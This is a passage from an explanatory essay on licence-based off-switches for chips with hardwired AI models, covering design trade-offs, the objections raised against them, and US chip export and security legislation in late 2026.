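Customer support could be more expensive than either. If one renewal in a thousand failed, a thousand people a day would have a device that didn't work. The company might also go bankrupt and leave nobody to issue licences. In return, the maker could disable a dangerously flawed model without waiting for owners to return their devices. But it couldn't single out people who misuse the model, because a licence request doesn't include their conversations.

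A longer licence lets a device work through longer outages, but it also lets the device run longer after the authoriser decides to stop it. If a device uses its allowance steadily over $L$ days and requests a new one halfway through, it can survive an outage of $L/2$ days but may keep running for up to $L$ days after that decision. With a 90-day licence, the device can survive a 45-day outage, and a thief could use it for up to 90 days.

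Devices that must not stop need another solution. If a robot's licence expires while its language model is deciding how to move a patient, the robot could finish the movement and refuse to start another, or ordinary software could bring it to a safe position. A medical monitor should sound its alarms through separate electronics that need no licence. When the licence expires, the monitor's language model could slow to 20 tokens a second, which is fast enough to explain a reading but too slow to produce spam on a large scale. This slow mode is similar to FlexHEG's permanent basic rules. If even slow operation would be dangerous, the manufacturer should leave out the off-switch.

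### Objections and replies

Chipmakers have publicly opposed built-in off-switches. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they would give hackers and hostile governments a permanent weakness to exploit and damage trust in American technology. An attacker who gained control of the licensing system could stop chips used by hospitals and businesses as well as those used by criminals. Petrie's design has no remote "off" command, so an attacker would have to interrupt renewals or destroy the signing keys. He proposes keeping backup keys in several places and making licences last long enough for a broken connection to be restored. These measures reduce a risk that chips without an off-switch don't have.

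The off-switch also gives power to whoever holds the keys. A government could refuse licences to a rival country or a critical newspaper. Petrie would divide this power by requiring several independent parties to approve each licence. If $k$ of $n$ parties have to sign, a thief needs $k$ keys to forge a licence, but any $n - k + 1$ parties can stop every chip by refusing to sign. Raising $k$ therefore makes licences harder to forge but lets a smaller group withhold them. If three of five parties have to sign, it takes three to block a licence, and if all five have to sign, any one of them can block it.

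Petrie and colleagues admit that a worldwide system to control computing could be abused. They argue that chips that prove claims but don't enforce rules would give governments no new power to coerce anyone. This seems a good reason to prefer proof over enforcement. Also, a government that buys hardwired chips so that no foreign company can switch off its AI would probably not want chips with a foreign off-switch.

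The transistors account for a small part of the cost. The chip designer also has to fit the blocks into the layout, test them and help run a licensing service for as long as the chips are in use. Petrie points out that designers routinely add circuits from other companies, so adding these blocks would not be unusual. The cost would probably be tolerable for an expensive data-centre chip. But TOM would cost only 9 dollars to make, by the earlier estimate, so a few dollars of support per device would be a large addition.

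Physical tampering is hardest for someone who wants to unlock many chips. Petrie notes that the most common tools for editing finished circuits are too coarse for processes below 7 nanometres, and an attacker would have to make thousands of precise edits on each chip. A government laboratory might still succeed. Ansari therefore suggests that controls should aim to reveal tampering instead of making it impossible, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency verifies nuclear material. This could work in data centres that accept inspections, but it is impractical for consumer devices such as hearing aids, where inspectors would have to check millions of units.

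Even a perfect lock couldn't distinguish harmful uses of a model from legitimate ones. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a search for software vulnerabilities, which looks the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. They expect FlexHEG to govern only the models that need the most computing power, and a model hardwired into a small chip is among those that need the least.

### US proposals in December 2026

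Congress has been working on a much milder control, the Chip Security Act, meant to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Senate then included it in its version of the annual defence bill. The Trump administration discussed such measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them by November.

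Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports, citing unnamed sources, that in early December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the Act in the final defence bill. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

The Act would require exported AI chips to have a security mechanism that shows whether someone has diverted them. The version in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) accepts software that times signals to a trusted server, regular inspections, or a reliable company's statement that all the chips are accounted for. It does not direct the government to require kill switches, geographic locks or hardware changes for location checks. The final rule would be due a year after the Act became law. Eastland reports that the bill changed little in the final negotiations.

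The chip industry objected even to tracking, which a group that includes Nvidia called untested and possibly infeasible, according to Eastland. Nvidia has since moved towards tracking with Fleet Intelligence, a tool for managing large numbers of GPUs that it introduced to customers in May (NVIDIA, 2026). Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, explains that the tool can report a GPU's location but not disable it, and doubts that it will prevent smuggling while customers can decline to use it.

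On 30 November, Nvidia made the software compulsory for neoclouds (companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers over 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will also inspect chips in person after delivery. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no timetable and did not explain how it would verify locations. It adds that knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal who is using it over the network.

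### Do export rules reach hardwired chips?

US export rules define restricted AI chips mainly by performance, not by the age of the manufacturing process. The main measure, total processing performance, is roughly a chip's maximum number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to countries such as China. An H200 scores about 16,000.

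The HC1's score is uncertain. Generating 17,000 tokens a second takes about 272 trillion operations, which gives a score of about 2,200 with 8-bit arithmetic or 4,400 with 16-bit, both below the limit. But the rule is based on the chip's theoretical maximum, and if all 32 layers can work at once, the score could be up to 32 times as high. Regulators would also have to decide whether multiplying by a permanently fixed number counts as ordinary multiplication. On the lowest estimate, the HC1 has about a seventh of the H200's score, although it generates text 74 times as fast for a single user.

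A hardwired chip made on an older process is therefore still covered if its total score is high enough. A second test covers some weaker chips with high performance for their area. It counts only the area made with the newer transistor type, which the HC1 also uses, so it seems not to apply to chips made on older processes. Phone-sized designs are far below the limits, and TOM, for example, would score about 100.

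The Chip Security Act uses the same export categories and adds products that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar", which could include a hardwired card. It applies only to chips designed or marketed for data centres, so HC1 cards could be covered, but chips in hearing aids and phones would not. Because the Act allows inspections instead, a covered card wouldn't necessarily need a security circuit.

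Two related measures also focus on powerful chips. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the same defence bill, requires licences to export chips above one performance level and forbids exports to certain countries above another, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). A Commerce Department rule, in force since 19 November, requires licences for some shipments to foreign data centres that supply substantial computing power to Chinese companies, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026).

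None of these measures depends on which model a hardwired chip contains. A card with an outdated chatbot and one with a secret model trained for hacking would get the same score if their circuits were equally fast. A US rule of January 2025 would have restricted exports of the most advanced secret weights, but the government withdrew it that May. Limits on finished chips also don't stop China from building its own hardwired models with older equipment. The third measure in the defence bill, the Match Act, presses US allies to restrict sales of that equipment.
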